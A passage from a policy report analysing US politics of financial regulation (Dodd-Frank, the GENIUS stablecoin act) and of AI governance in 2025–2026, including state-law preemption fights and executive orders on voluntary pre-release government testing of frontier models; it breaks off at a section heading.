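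The negotiators weakened the limit by letting banks keep swaps on interest rates and currencies, which made up most of the market. Regulators then postponed the deadline for many banks until July 2015. In December 2014, Congress used a spending bill to repeal most of what was left of the limit. The House passed the bill by 219 to 206 and the Senate by 56 to 40. Elizabeth Warren led the opposition and had some Republican allies, including David Vitter of Louisiana. Obama signed the bill to keep the government open. Lincoln's limit now covers only certain swaps based on bundled loans.

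The Senate passed its reform bill 59 to 39 on May 20, 2010, and Obama signed the final act on July 21. Kaufman voted for the bill although he thought it did too little about the largest banks, as the University of Delaware Library's *Dodd-Frank* notes. In July 2011 those banks had not been broken up and the main limits on their trading had not yet taken effect, so the populists had lost on size. They had done better on derivatives, because Dodd-Frank ended much of the 2000 exemption by requiring many swaps to go through clearing houses, which stand between the two parties and collect collateral from both.

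### The GENIUS Act, 2025

A stablecoin is a digital token meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. Traders use stablecoins to buy and sell other crypto assets, and issuers keep dollars or short-term government debt in reserve. The GENIUS Act created the first federal licenses for issuers and set rules for their reserves.

Some of the investors behind the act are now resisting AI rules. Andreessen and Horowitz's firm, a16z, was one of the three main donors to Fairshake, the crypto industry's political fund. According to Fortune (2025), the industry was among the country's top political spenders in the 2024 campaign. Crypto funds spent about $40 million against Brown, the sponsor of the 2010 size cap, who by then chaired the Senate Banking Committee. He lost, though the money may not have decided the race, since Trump carried Ohio by 11 points. It did show other Democrats that the industry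 could spend heavily against them if they opposed it. In the White House, David Sacks was responsible for both crypto and AI. According to CoinDesk's *GENIUS Act for Stablecoins Passes House* (2025), he and leading Republicans had promised a law that year.

Senate Republicans needed Democratic votes to end debate on the stablecoin bill, and Warren helped persuade enough Democrats to block it in the first procedural vote, on May 8. She wanted amendments, including one to stop Trump from profiting from stablecoins while in office, because his family's company had issued its own. CBS News counted more than 100 amendments from both parties. Some Democrats accepted a revised text that did little about Trump's own interests. It restricted stablecoins issued by publicly traded companies outside finance but not by privately held ones.

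The Senate passed the bill on June 17 by 68 to 30. Mayer Brown's *GENIUS Act Signed into Law* (2025) counts 17 Democrats in favor, but the roll call that White reproduces shows 18. Josh Hawley and Rand Paul were the only Republicans to vote against it. Hawley feared that technology companies would issue their own money, while Paul saw no need for federal regulation. Opponents in the Democratic caucus included Warren, Sanders, Schumer, Klobuchar and Van Hollen.

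Hardline House Republicans then delayed the bill. They wanted a guaranteed ban on a digital dollar issued by the Federal Reserve, and they blocked House floor business until Trump met with them. The Dispatch's *GENIUS Act Represents a Major Milestone for Crypto Regulation* (2025) describes a week of infighting over three crypto bills. The House passed the GENIUS Act on July 17 by 308 to 122, and Trump signed it the next day. EY's *House passes Senate's stablecoins regulation bill, 308-122, clearing measure for President's signature* (2025) reports that 102 Democrats supported it, including Jeffries. The Democrats who will lead the two chambers in January 2027 were therefore on opposite sides, which is a reason to assess their positions on technology companies separately.

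The act has exposed a second dispute, between crypto companies and banks. Banks feared that customers would move deposits into stablecoins that paid interest, so Congress barred issuers from paying it. The ban did not clearly cover crypto exchanges such as Coinbase, which could offer rewards on coins issued by other companies.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had to interpret this gap. In February, the OCC (2026) proposed presuming that certain payments through other companies broke the ban unless the issuer proved otherwise. The final rules, issued in October, dropped the presumption. Roll Call's *Stablecoin yield rule revives crypto vs. banking industry fight* (2026) explains that exchanges may not pay customers simply for holding or using a coin, but that the OCC will judge other rewards case by case. The American Bankers Association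 said this would preserve the status quo for crypto platforms, and the Blockchain Association thanked the OCC for listening. As with the "begin construction" rule for wind and solar farms, Trump's appointees got to decide a detail that had been left unsettled.

Community bankers also sued the OCC in October, claiming it had no authority to grant national trust charters to crypto companies (Williams 2026, *ICBA sues OCC over trust charters*). The dispute over interest has complicated the Clarity Act, a broader bill on crypto markets that the House passed in July 2025. The bill failed again in the Senate in September 2026 (Popowicz 2026, *US Clarity Act fails again in Senate*). Its latest text would let regulators stop previously allowed interest payments if community banks lost too many deposits. A lawyer told Roll Call that this provision might ease some doubts about the bill, now that the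 OCC's rule looks less restrictive, and that a smaller version of the bill might pass before the new Congress meets.

The one-year test is hard to apply here because the act had not taken effect by July 18, 2026. *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) gives January 18, 2027, as the start date for both the act and the rule. Until then, companies can issue coins under the older, looser arrangements. That is closer to the investors' position than to Warren's, so the investors still count as the winners, but part of their advantage comes from the delay.

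### When a crisis helps populists

The table sets out the position just before each main vote, except for the last row. The attention ratings are estimates.

| | Deposit insurance, May 1933 | Derivatives, Sept. 1998 | Bank size, early May 2010 | Stablecoins, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Will the government insure deposits? | Will Congress stop the CFTC from writing rules? | Will Congress cap the size of banks? | Will Congress license issuers? |
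| Who can act alone | Nobody | The CFTC, until Congress stops it | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who can block | Either chamber, or Roosevelt | Either chamber, or Clinton | Either chamber, a filibuster, or Obama | Either chamber, a filibuster, or Trump |
| Default outcome | Depositors bear the losses | The CFTC may write rules | The largest banks stay whole | State licenses, no federal ones |
| Public attention | Very high | Low | High on banks, lower on size caps | Low to moderate |
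| Deadline or must-pass bill | None, but Glass's reform carried it | October spending bill | None, but a popular reform bill was moving | Trump wanted a law by August |
| Policy one year on | Temporary insurance up to $2,500 | No new rules on swaps | Largest banks whole | Act signed but not yet in force |

Public anger at banks was high in both 1933 and 2010, so it cannot explain why the results differed. The consequences of inaction explain more. In May 1933 many banks were still shut, and a senator who voted against deposit insurance left constituents exposed to the next run. By May 2010 the government had rescued the banks, and most of the largest had repaid the money. Rejecting a cap on the size of banks such as Citigroup put nobody's savings at immediate risk, partly because deposit insurance protected ordinary customers from the kind of losses that drove the demand for reform in 1933.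 The near-collapse of Long-Term Capital Management created even less pressure for the derivatives regulation Born wanted, because banks rescued the fund before the public felt any harm.

Senators in 2010 could also respond to the anger without breaking up any bank. The main bill created a consumer agency and tightened supervision, which was enough for most of the Democrats who voted against the caps. In 1933 the insurance was part of the main bill, so voting for reform meant voting for it.

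The industry was also more divided in 1933. Deposit insurance benefited thousands of small banks at the expense of a few large ones, and the small banks had customers in every congressional district. Smaller banks would have gained only indirectly from the 2010 caps, so they had less reason to lobby for them. The fight over stablecoin interest is more like the one in 1933, because community banks expect to lose deposits themselves.

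An AI accident would therefore help populists most if people were still being hurt when Congress voted. If the developer had already withdrawn the faulty model and paid the victims, it would be in roughly the position of the banks in 2010, and Congress would probably impose new testing and reporting duties rather than break it up. The populists' chances would improve if smaller AI companies stood to gain from rules that applied only to the frontier developers, and would improve further if a committee chair put those rules in the main bill from the start, as Lincoln did with swaps.

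## The attempt to override state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

The investors got the federal stablecoin law they wanted within months of Trump's return to office. They have found it harder to get a federal rule that would stop states from making their own AI rules. Members of Congress have proposed half a dozen versions since May 2025, but none has become law.

Overriding state law with federal law is called preemption. The Constitution ranks federal law above state law, so Congress can forbid states to regulate a subject, and a judge can set aside a state law that conflicts with a federal one. Some federal rules set only a minimum that states may exceed, as they may with the minimum wage. The investors wanted a federal limit on how strictly states could regulate AI, and in 2025 they wanted it accompanied by almost no federal AI rules.

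Because Congress had passed no general AI law, the default outcome in each of these disputes was that state laws stayed in force and states could add more. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reported nearly 100 such laws and almost 1,000 proposals in July 2025.

Republicans disagree about whether differing state AI laws are a problem, though the hawks mostly stayed out of the dispute. Investors and most developers say fifty sets of rules are costly to follow, especially for startups, and that a large state can end up regulating the whole country. Populists doubt that Congress would ever replace the state protections it removed. Social conservatives want their legislatures to be free to restrict chatbots that talk to children. Governors and attorneys general are defending powers they already use. Giovanni Capriglione, the Republican who wrote Texas's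 AI law, took his objections to Senator John Cornyn and to Cruz's staff, according to Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025).

### The tax bill, May to July 2025

The attempt began when House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI models to the tax bill, which needed no Democratic votes. But budget bills of this kind are supposed to contain only budget measures. Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee and controlled the Senate's text, therefore turned the ban into a funding condition, under which states that regulated AI would lose federal broadband grants.

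Senators disagreed about how much funding states would lose. Reuters' *US Senate debates whether to adopt revised state AI regulation ban* (2025) reported that Cruz first put a $42 billion fund at risk and then limited the threat to a new $500 million. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, insisted that the revised wording still put the whole $42 billion at risk. Her account, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, also lists the opponents as 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and groups as politically far apart as the Heritage Foundation and the Center for American Progress.

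In late June, Cruz made a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. The ban would last five years, and states could still protect children online and artists' voices and likenesses. Blackburn then withdrew, saying the new wording could still let Big Tech exploit children, artists and conservatives. She joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the whole provision, and early on July 1 the Senate adopted it 99 to 1, with only Tillis voting against it.

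The margin exaggerates how many senators cared about removing the ban. All 47 members of the Democratic caucus wanted it out, so four Republicans were enough to remove it, and once the deal with Blackburn had collapsed, nobody gained by voting to keep it. MeriTalk noted that Cruz voted to strike his own provision. Axios's report (2025) that the ban was already struggling for support before the vote is better evidence of its weakness. The House could have tried to restore the ban, but that meant reopening a tax bill that Trump wanted by July 4.

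A year later the state laws were still in force, so the populists and their allies had won. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) identified the losers as Silicon Valley leaders and two White House advisers, Sacks and Michael Kratsios, and reported that the AI provision had been the top priority of Microsoft and Meta.

### The defense bill, late 2025

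In November 2025 Trump called for a single federal standard, in either the annual defense bill or a separate one. Cruz told Fox News that talks were continuing but that "it is the White House that is driving". Weaver and Cease record that a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress in opposition, citing the risks to children. In early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the defense bill was not the right place for the measure, which never came to a vote.

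In 2018 a few negotiators were able to delete the ZTE penalties from the defense bill. Adding a clause to override state AI laws was harder, because it required the consent of leaders in both chambers and of enough Democrats to overcome a filibuster. The people responsible for the defense bill, which both parties had to pass, also had little reason to endanger it for a measure the Senate had just rejected 99 to 1.

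### The order of December 11, 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 that same month, with Cruz, Lutnick and Sacks at his side. The full text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave the administration several ways to press the states:

- The Justice Department had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court.
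- The Commerce Department had 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The listed states would lose the part of their broadband money that does not go into building networks, as far as federal law allowed.
- Other agencies had to consider making grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce such laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when a state law that makes a model alter "truthful outputs" conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive business practices. The FCC had to consider a federal disclosure standard that would displace state ones.
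- Sacks and the president's science adviser had to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

That draft bill could not displace lawful state rules on child safety, most rules on data centers, or rules on a state's own purchases of AI. Supporters could cite these exceptions when critics raised child safety. But the exceptions apply only to the proposal to Congress, so the task force can still challenge a child-safety law.

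The administration was slow to carry out the order. The Commerce Department had not published its list by late April, and the FCC's deadline was counted from its publication. The Justice Department's first target was the only state law the order had named, a Colorado act meant to stop AI systems from discriminating in areas such as lending and hiring. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had sued Colorado on April 9, and the department asked to join the case on April 24. It argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it held companies responsible for unintended racial or sexual disparities while exempting programs that promote diversity (Justice Department 2026). That argument would not help against a state law on safety testing. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the department's announcement did not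 mention the task force.

Colorado backed down before any court had ruled. On May 14 Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a bill replacing the state's AI law with one that mainly requires companies to notify people. This is the clearest gain the investors can credit to the executive branch, but the order was not the only cause. Polis had expressed misgivings when he signed the original law in 2024, and the legislature had already postponed it in 2025. On July 1 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a statement that laws like Colorado's original one conflict with federal law. Colorado had already repealed that law by then (Sequeira 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

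Minnesota's legislature nonetheless voted 197 to 1 to ban "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images, and xAI sued in July. The Justice Department filed a statement on August 18 arguing that the ban went further than federal law, but took no position on whether the judge should suspend it (The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*). The judge declined to suspend the ban on September 4, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). The state's lawyers had stressed that such software produces child sexual abuse material, so the administration had backed xAI in a dispute over an issue its own order had tried to set aside.

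The order did not stop other legislatures. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, found that after six months states were regulating AI more, with narrower bills on chatbots, employment and catastrophic risk. He attributes the narrowing to governors who had vetoed or blocked broader bills. By late November neither the Justice Department nor the FTC had won a ruling that federal law displaces a state AI law. Unless that changes by December 11, the one-year test will give the populists this round too, with Colorado as the exception. (A second Justice Department task force, which Dille (2026) describes in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, dates from November and has a different job.)

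### Preemption in exchange for safety rules, 2026

The White House sent Congress its recommendations on March 20, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a more demanding 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them.

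In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. The draft defined this as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Independent auditors licensed by the Commerce Department would have checked the companies. An explanatory document from Trahan's office, quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), listed the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois among those the bill would "federalize". The draft did not distinguish federalizing these laws from preempting them.

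The draft met broad opposition. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", and two union presidents answered with a "hard no". The trade group NetChoice feared that the audits would expose trade secrets. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, liked the audits but opposed the preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also advocates safety rules, had already bought advertisements in Trahan's home state. The White House was also wary of strict duties on companies. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported that many observers expected the draft to die in committee.

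Obernolte and Trahan narrowed their proposal and introduced it on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of risks, outside audits and incident reports. States would keep their general laws, their protections for minors, their rules for businesses that use AI, and control of their own purchases. According to the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the duties would fall on developers in two tiers, measured over 36 months:

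| Tier | Gross revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a risk plan, follow it and pay for a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same, plus assessments by a licensed verifier |

The spending test matters because a well-funded laboratory can train a dangerous model before it has many customers. The Commerce Department could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. However, the official in charge, whom the commerce secretary appoints, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. An official friendly to the industry could therefore exempt companies from the law, much as the Treasury's guidance narrowed the wind and solar credits, while a stricter successor could not cover companies below the original thresholds. The bill went to two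 House committees the day it was introduced, and neither has acted on it. Trahan's November revision would make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed, instead of a maximum.

Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating a different bargain and were close to agreement in July, but the market news service Newsquawk (2026), relaying Punchbowl, reported that a dispute with Anthropic had held them up. The company reportedly wanted mandatory public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department a standing power to seek injunctions. The report is secondhand and relies on unnamed sources, but it fits Cruz's decision to cancel a committee vote before the August recess. Cruz attributed the cancellation to his work on child safety. By September, Gold (2026) was hearing that the senators' bill was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027 (*Bipartisan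 AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*).

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays the bill's terms from Reuters. They went well beyond those of the House bill. Developers would have a duty to design their most capable models to prevent catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could appeal to a federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests, and they had published no text.

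In 2025, Cruz offered the states' defenders only a shorter ban with exceptions. A year later, he was negotiating over a federal power to stop a product launch. The table shows how the terms changed.

| Attempt | Who chose the text | Who or what blocked it | What developers would accept in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax bill, May–July 2025 | House Republican leaders, then Cruz | Democrats and at least four Republican senators | Nothing |
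| Defense bill, Nov.–Dec. 2025 | Congressional leaders, pressed by Trump | The same leaders, for lack of votes | Nothing settled |
| Executive order, Dec. 2025 | Trump and Sacks | Limits of federal law, late agency work, a Minnesota judge | Nothing |
| Draft of June 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan | Opposition in both parties, industry and unions | Risk plans and audits |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan | No committee action | Audits and emergency suspension |
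| Senate draft, Sept. 2026 | Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | No agreed text | Duty of care and blocked releases |

### Why the investors turned to the White House

The investors needed a new law, which their opponents could block with four Republican senators on the tax bill or any 41 senators on an ordinary bill. The two must-pass bills did not help the investors, because the people in charge of those bills cared more about tax cuts and the military than about AI.

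Preemption also creates organized opponents in every state. Putting the clause deep inside a tax bill was a reasonable way to seek the quiet passage that Wilson thought such measures need. Governors and attorneys general noticed it anyway because it took away their authority, and they had the staff, press offices and access to senators to oppose it.

By 2026 a third obstacle had appeared. A bill needs Democratic votes in the Senate, and Democrats now ask for binding safety rules in exchange for preemption. The investors dislike those rules about as much as the state laws the rules would replace. As states pass stricter laws, preempting them requires larger concessions, which is consistent with the worked example earlier in the report.

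The investors needed only the president's signature for an executive order, and Sacks worked in the White House. Moe and Howell's argument about a president's freedom to move first explains both why an order was attractive and why it disappointed, since a president can use one to start lawsuits and withhold some grants but not to repeal a state law. Trump also used the order to ask for legislation. If he meant it mainly to push Congress into acting, it has not worked so far.

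### Were the votes about children and broadband?

There is a good case that opposition to overriding state AI laws had little to do with the AI companies themselves. The Republicans who objected in 2025 told Axios that their states had useful AI laws and that the ban endangered popular internet grants. Blackburn was concerned about Nashville's musicians. The attorneys general wrote about children, as did Minnesota's attorney general. Even Trump's order made an exception for child safety. If this reading is right, a preemption bill that preserved broadband funding and protections for children and artists would pass easily, and the populists' dislike of concentrated power would matter little.

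The compromise of June 2025 was a partial test of whether better drafting would have helped. It offered exceptions for children and artists and collapsed within days. But Blackburn said the exceptions were too weak, so her withdrawal does not show that better drafting would have failed. The draft of June 2026 is a better test. It had no broadband penalty and left laws on the use of AI alone, yet Roy, the unions and the safety groups rejected it. Some critics still raised child safety, which the bill barely touched. But this draft never reached a vote, and NetChoice's complaint about audits shows that not all the objections came from defenders of state law.

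Concerns about children and local money probably explain why the 2025 Senate vote was so lopsided, and suspicion of the companies explains why opposition continued after the sponsors had addressed most of those concerns. Blackburn expressed both concern for children and suspicion of the companies when she accused technology companies of exploiting children. A forecaster should therefore read the exceptions in the next preemption bill before counting votes. Strong exceptions could bring back much of the Republican middle, including senators who voted to strike the ban in 2025. They are unlikely to win over Hawley or Bannon's followers, and they would not meet the Democrats' demand for federal safety rules.

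## Government testing of AI models before release

The president's freedom to act alone helped the investors again in May 2026, when a phone call persuaded Trump not to sign an order on testing new AI models. He signed a slightly weaker version twelve days later. Since then his administration has finished a testing framework without publishing it, let a plan for an industry regulator stall, and lost several of the officials who ran the policy.

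### The alarm over Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Attackers could use such a tool to break into systems before the owners knew about the flaws, so Anthropic limited Mythos to selected partners in a program called Project Glasswing. OpenAI soon showed a similar model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, to its own select group. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a commentary from the Washington policy institute CSIS, describes federal agencies scrambling to get access to Mythos.

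Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about the banks. He and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called leading financial executives to an urgent meeting about the model. Bessent does not oversee AI testing, but Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, listened to him. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that she helped reopen contact with Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon.

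National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross led work on a response, and his office began meeting the big AI companies at the end of April. Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect the financial system, according to *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026). Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved.

Other officials contradicted one another in public. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying whether future models should go through a process "just like an FDA drug", which a company cannot sell until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. Wiles and David Sacks quickly played this down, and Hassett later said that nobody wanted a giant new bureaucracy. On May 6 Wiles wrote that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers",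 according to Bloomberg Government's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026).

They also disagreed about whether a civilian office or the security agencies should do the testing. The civilian candidate was the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had recently announced new testing agreements with developers. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* reports that staff had to take the announcement down within days and were not told why.

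CSIS counts Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that had already agreed to let the center test their models for security risks before release. Those agreements matter for the forecast because, if Trump signed nothing, the largest developers would still be submitting models voluntarily, on terms each had negotiated separately.

### The White House camps

TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), relaying Politico's reporting, describes three camps among senior officials. The table also includes the populists, who were pressing Trump from outside the White House.

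| Leading figures | What they wanted in May 2026 | Closest group |
|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Light regulation and no settled government role in reviewing models | Accelerationist investors |
| Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy Emil Michael | Tighter restrictions on models like Mythos, to keep them from China | National security hawks |
| Wiles and Bessent | Companies voluntarily show the government new models first | Pro-business middle |
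| Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies | Mandatory testing | Antitrust populists |

This account comes from two anonymous officials, at least one of whom hoped to revive the voluntary order. Sacks did not comment, so the description of his position comes partly from people who had just lost to him in this dispute. In his own, narrower remarks, he told Fox Business that Chinese and other foreign models would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months, so the country should strengthen its systems now. With that view, he could accept the order's defensive measures and still oppose a review of American models.

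Michael is harder to place. The officials counted him as a hawk in May, but in October Curi put him with Sacks, among those who feared that new rules would slow the developers. He may have changed his mind, or he may have held both views, since an official can want to keep a dangerous model away from China and still oppose a government review of every new model. A forecaster who had classed him as a hawk in May would have wrongly expected him to support testing in October.

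Cairncross did not belong to any faction. An official in The Daily Beast's *Rift Emerges Inside White House Over AI Regulation* calls him "caught in the middle" between what the industry wants and the government's security.

### The cancelled signing

Most of the order that Cairncross's office prepared dealt with the government's own computers. It told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to issue binding instructions for civilian networks and called for hiring more security specialists. The Treasury would run a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, in voluntary cooperation with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure.

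The disputed part came in the third section, which Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, describe from a leaked draft. The process would have worked as follows:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) leads classified tests that set a threshold for dangerous capabilities.
2. A developer may ask the government whether its new model crosses the threshold and counts as a "covered frontier model".
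3. If it does, the developer may give the government and "trusted partners" access before the public release, for up to 90 days.
4. They look for vulnerabilities and patch them before anyone else can use the model to attack.

The draft stated that nothing in the section authorized a mandatory license or permit for releasing a model. One White House official said that all the companies consulted had nevertheless committed to taking part.

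On Wednesday, May 20, the White House invited leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. It cancelled the event about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying in. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

Sacks had called Trump that morning without telling the officials responsible. Sacks had given up his White House post earlier in the year and now co-chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which has no power to block an order. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, he raised the concern of some in the industry that a voluntary review could become a licensing system. Another source thought that Trump simply hated regulation, in which case he would have needed little persuading.

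Days earlier, Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's movement had sent the president a letter urging him to make testing mandatory. The letter showed how little the investors' view represented Trump's supporters. But Trump could act without their support, and Sacks reached him on the day of the decision with a request that was easy to grant.

The way the officials wrote the order probably helped Sacks. They kept the draft confidential, asked company representatives to sign non-disclosure agreements, and skipped the usual process in which departments comment on one another's proposals. That process is slow, but it forces objectors to bargain over the text. Anyone left out of it has a reason to go straight to the president, and a late appeal does more damage than an early comment.

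### What changed by June 2

Trump signed a new version on June 2. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls its text nearly identical to the leaked draft. CSIS identifies one notable change, a cut in the government's early access from 90 days to 30. The signed order kept the Treasury clearinghouse, the threshold set by classified tests, and voluntary participation.

The new order sets deadlines for agencies, not companies. It gives the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, 30 days to prioritize defending the government's most sensitive networks (Federal Register, 2026).

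The shorter window was a concession to developers, who lose time to rivals that don't wait for the government. It also made the testing more practical. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. If all six had gone through a 90-day review, the testers would have been reviewing about six models at any time, compared with about two under a 30-day review. The calculation assumes evenly spaced releases, but it suggests that the security side lost less from the shorter window than the difference in days would imply.

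CSIS concludes that accelerationists "still rule the roost". It argues that the order extends existing practice to more agencies instead of changing what the companies do, and that a few technology executives can delay a presidential order. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) supports this reading, as it introduces the order with a list of the president's deregulatory achievements, including the December order against state AI laws.

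The order can also be read as a lasting gain for security officials. Before it, a small civilian office tested models under separate agreements. The order gave the intelligence agencies a part in deciding which models deserve attention, and a later president could make the same process compulsory without designing it, a possibility Sacks feared. But the order gave the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and Cairncross's office only consulting roles on the clearinghouse, although they have much of the government's expertise. It also gave Wiles a part in designating covered models, which CSIS took as a sign that political judgment would count for more than technical judgment.

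The two readings compare the June order with different starting points. The order is a clear victory for the investors compared with Hassett's drug-approval idea, but a partial defeat compared with Sacks's position on the morning of May 21, because it gave the government a formal role. The one-year test falls on June 2, 2027. If nothing changes by then, the middle will have won, because the voluntary framework will be closest to what Wiles and Bessent wanted, though the investors will have gotten the shorter window.

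Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that early access has drawbacks. Besides the delay, officials who choose the trusted partners can favor some companies over others, and a voluntary program can become the template for a mandatory one. Frazier and Rozenshtein still prefer written rules, because without them the government gets access through back channels, case by case, and will write much harsher rules in a panic after a serious attack.

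Within weeks of signing an order that disclaimed licensing, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Axios judged that the controls effectively created a licensing regime that could extend to other laboratories. Sacks had been right that the government might start deciding which models companies could release. But Lutnick used existing export powers, so blocking the voluntary framework would not have stopped him.

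### An unpublished framework and a stalled regulator

On August 3 an official confirmed that the administration had finished the voluntary framework and would discuss it with companies the next day. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the official gave no details of its contents. Because the administration has not published the framework, outsiders cannot tell what participating developers agree to or whether they keep their commitments. Much of the back-channel problem that Frazier and Rozenshtein described therefore remains.

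By early October, the government had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Curi. These leading developers submitted models without a legal duty to do so, which weakens the argument that reviews work only if they are mandatory. Their participation is weaker evidence of how a developer that expects to fail would act, because a company can stop taking part when a review becomes inconvenient.

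During the summer officials also circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organization covering companies that make the most advanced models. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* relies on two people who had seen the draft. The best-known such body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules for stockbrokers, examines them and can expel them.

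FINRA works because federal law requires most brokers to join it and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. A president cannot create a duty to join by executive order. Without a new statute, an AI version would depend on the government's purchasing power or the companies' voluntary cooperation, and a developer that disliked a ruling could leave. A regulator run by their own industry might still have suited the investors better than a federal one, but they had reason to hesitate because it would be a permanent institution that Congress could later strengthen.

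### September

In September several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human survival, and leaders of the big laboratories asked for a slower pace. Companies supposedly harmed by testing rules in May were now asking for stricter ones. This removed one of Sacks's arguments, that he was passing on the industry's concerns.

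Trump dismissed the warnings in a September 14 post, calling the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a "HOAX" and asking when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them. He also wrote that China's president, Xi Jinping, would do nothing to stand in the way of AI. Gold (2026) disagreed in the opinion column *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, arguing that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" set him apart even from Xi.

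Some Republicans in Congress disagreed with Trump too. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to create a federal program that would assess and monitor AI systems. Their letter said that swarms of AI agents had already hacked into public websites and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, lists other efforts across party lines:

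- Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had a bill requiring a "kill switch" that a person could use to shut a system down.
- Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan were promoting their FRONTIER Act.
- Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, were founding a caucus for small AI businesses that would also work on federal rules.

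These Republicans did not form a bloc. Hawley wants government evaluation because he distrusts the companies, while Fry wants small businesses to have a say in the rules. Only the Hawley-Blumenthal bill was close to what Bannon had asked for in his letter.

Speaker Mike Johnson could ignore them all, because he decides what reaches the House floor. He said on September 13 that Congress should "not smother American innovation" and signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that ran past Election Day. In the Senate, the bill's sponsors needed floor time from the majority leader, John Thune, who was negotiating his own AI bill and had little reason to help a rival one. Solender notes that Congress tends to cooperate across party lines after crises, as it did after the pandemic and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. Lawmakers had heard many warnings about AI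 by September, but no comparable disaster had occurred.

### The task force and the testing center

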